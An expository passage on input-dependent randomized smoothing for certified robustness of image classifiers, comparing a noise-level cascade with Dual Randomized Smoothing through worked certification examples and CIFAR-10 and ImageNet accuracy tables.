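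The cascade also stops too early for some images. If the correct label has a probability of 0.55 at σ = 1.0 and 0.999 at σ = 0.25, the cascade stops at σ = 1.0 with a radius of 0.13. Using σ = 0.25 alone would give a radius of 0.77. In another CIFAR-10 test, raising the threshold for stopping from a bare majority (0.5) to 0.6 increased clean accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but reduced certified accuracy at r = 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

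Jeong and Shin also prove that a system may choose the σ with the largest radius if it measures the votes at every level. Each label's score is the largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p) over the noise levels, where p is the label's probability at noise level σ. The system returns the label with the highest score, and the certified radius is half its lead over the next label. In the cat example, if "dog" does no better at σ = 0.5, the scores are 0.64 and −0.52, so the radius is 0.58. They prefer the cascade because this rule always needs every noise level and more precise estimates of the votes.

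### Dual Randomized Smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* removes the need to compare noise levels by proving that the chosen σ stays the same near the input. The theorem requires only local constancy. If σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of an input x₀, the system returns the same label everywhere within

min(R_σ, σ(x₀)Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

Within R_σ, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with σ fixed at σ(x₀), so the usual certificate applies. Outside that distance, σ can change in any way without affecting the guarantee. In the main follow-up so far, Sun, Mao and Vechev formalised their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, using a tool described in a 2026 manuscript.

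A second use of smoothing proves that σ is locally constant. A separate network, the estimator, takes a noisy image and picks one of a few candidate noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Smoothing the estimator gives a majority choice of σ and a certified radius for that choice. The noise added for the estimator, σ_e, is at least as large as the largest candidate, so that the estimator's maximum certifiable radius does not lower the final maximum.

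Both certificates can fail because of sampling, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Each certificate is therefore allowed a failure probability of α/2. Halving α reduces the classifier's radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 copies, σ = 1.0 and 99% of votes for one label.

Here is the calculation for one image of a ship, with 10,000 copies for each vote and α = 0.001.

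1. Add noise with σ_e = 1.0 to the image. The estimator chooses σ = 0.5 on 8,500 copies. The lower bound on this probability, with a failure probability of 0.0005, is 0.838. The choice of σ is certified up to R_σ = 1.0 × 0.99 = 0.99.
2. Add noise with σ = 0.5 to the original image. The classifier returns "ship" on 9,900 copies. The lower bound is 0.986, which gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.21 ≈ 1.10.
3. Return "ship" with the smaller radius, 0.99.

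A classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 would have certified a radius of about 1.1, so the estimator reduces this image's certified radius by about 0.1. If no candidate σ had received a clear majority, the system would have certified nothing, no matter how confident the classifier's prediction was. Uncertain choices of σ can therefore lower clean accuracy too.

Training the estimator requires a good σ for each training image. Sun, Mao and Vechev measure the certified radius at each candidate σ with only 100 noisy copies, then turn the radii into target probabilities proportional to exp(radius). For radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the targets are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so a wrong choice is penalised heavily. For radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, they are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, because the choice makes little difference. Consistency regularisation makes the estimator's choice more stable under noise. A final step fine-tunes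 the classifier on images with the σ the estimator picks.

The theorem also allows a different network for each σ, so the estimator can send each image to one of several expert classifiers. The certificate stays valid because all inputs within R_σ go to the same expert. Sun, Mao and Vechev tested this with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another, produced by easy-image training, for σ = 1.0. Replacing weaker experts with these improved the combined system and required no change to the theory.

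### Comparing the dual system with the cascade

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* compares the dual system and the cascade on CIFAR-10 with the same three noise levels. The dual system uses a fine-tuned classifier, while the cascade uses a fine-tuned denoiser.

| Radius | Cascade | Dual system | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.5% | 70.5% | −6.0 | −7.8% |
| 0.25 | 54.8% | 57.5% | +2.7 | +4.9% |
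| 0.5 | 39.2% | 45.3% | +6.1 | +15.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.5% | 34.2% | +5.7 | +20.0% |
| 1.25 | 16.0% | 17.8% | +1.9 | +11.8% |
| 2.0 | 5.3% | 6.7% | +1.3 | +25.2% |

At each of the positive radii, the dual system has higher certified accuracy but the cascade has higher clean accuracy, so neither dominates the other. The lead at large radii looks bigger in relative terms than in absolute terms, since the 25% gain at r = 2.0 is only 1.3 percentage points.

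On ImageNet, with noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0, the dual system has higher certified accuracy than the cascade at r = 0.5 (60.6% against 55.8%) and at r = 1.0 (48.0% against 41.0%). The cascade has higher certified accuracy at r = 2.0 (25.2% against 17.0%) and slightly higher clean accuracy (75.0% against 74.0%).

### A fair comparison with fixed noise

With the off-the-shelf classifier, the dual system reaches 41.3% at r = 0.5, well below the 57.0% of the envelope over σ. Jeong and Shin consider such comparisons misleading because no single classifier achieves the whole envelope.

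The gap at a single radius is still a shortfall despite this argument, because an ordinary classifier with σ = 0.25, which anyone can deploy, reaches 57.0% at r = 0.5. A system that chooses σ for each input could also exceed the envelope. If it always chose the best σ and could certify its choice, it would count every image that any of the noise levels certifies, which is at least as many as the best single level certifies.

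A fair test therefore compares complete systems that use the same base classifier, certification budget and failure probability, and it includes every fixed σ. The next table shows this comparison for CIFAR-10 with the off-the-shelf classifier from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

| System | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
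| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, choosing from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Dual, choosing from 0.25 and 0.5 | 78.4% | 48.4% | 25.9% | 11.6% | 0% |

The classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 dominates the three-level dual system at r = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The dual system offers a new trade-off only at r = 2.0, where it has 20.3 points more clean accuracy and 1.4 points less certified accuracy than the classifier with σ fixed at 1.0. Many users would accept that exchange.

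The two-level version does better. At r = 1.0, it has 4.9 points more clean accuracy than the fixed σ = 0.5 classifier and 2.7 points less certified accuracy, so both are on the frontier. Its small lead at r = 1.5 is probably sampling error, because only images assigned σ = 0.5 can be certified at that radius, and the fixed classifier certifies those images equally well.

Fine-tuning does not remove the problem. The fine-tuned three-level system has 70.5% clean accuracy and 45.3% certified accuracy at r = 0.5, below the 73.5% and 49.5% of σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned dual system has 74.0% clean accuracy and 48.0% certified accuracy at r = 1.0, also below the 74.4% and 52.4% of σ fixed at 0.5.

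Input-dependent noise is therefore most useful at radii that the smaller noise levels cannot certify. At those radii, a fixed σ must be large for every image, so a system that uses less noise on difficult images can recover much of the lost clean accuracy. So far the cascade has done this more efficiently relative to its own fixed-noise baselines, although the two papers use different classifiers and denoisers.

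Both methods need more computation than a fixed σ. On one RTX 4090 graphics card with 10,000 copies, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 14.1 seconds with a fixed σ, 20.2 with the cascade and 22.6 with the dual system. The cascade's time varies by image, from 14 seconds if it stops at the first noise level to 42 if it needs all three. The dual system takes the same time for every image, but training its estimator can take a lot of computation. On ImageNet, finding the best σ for the training images took 42 hours on 128 of these cards.
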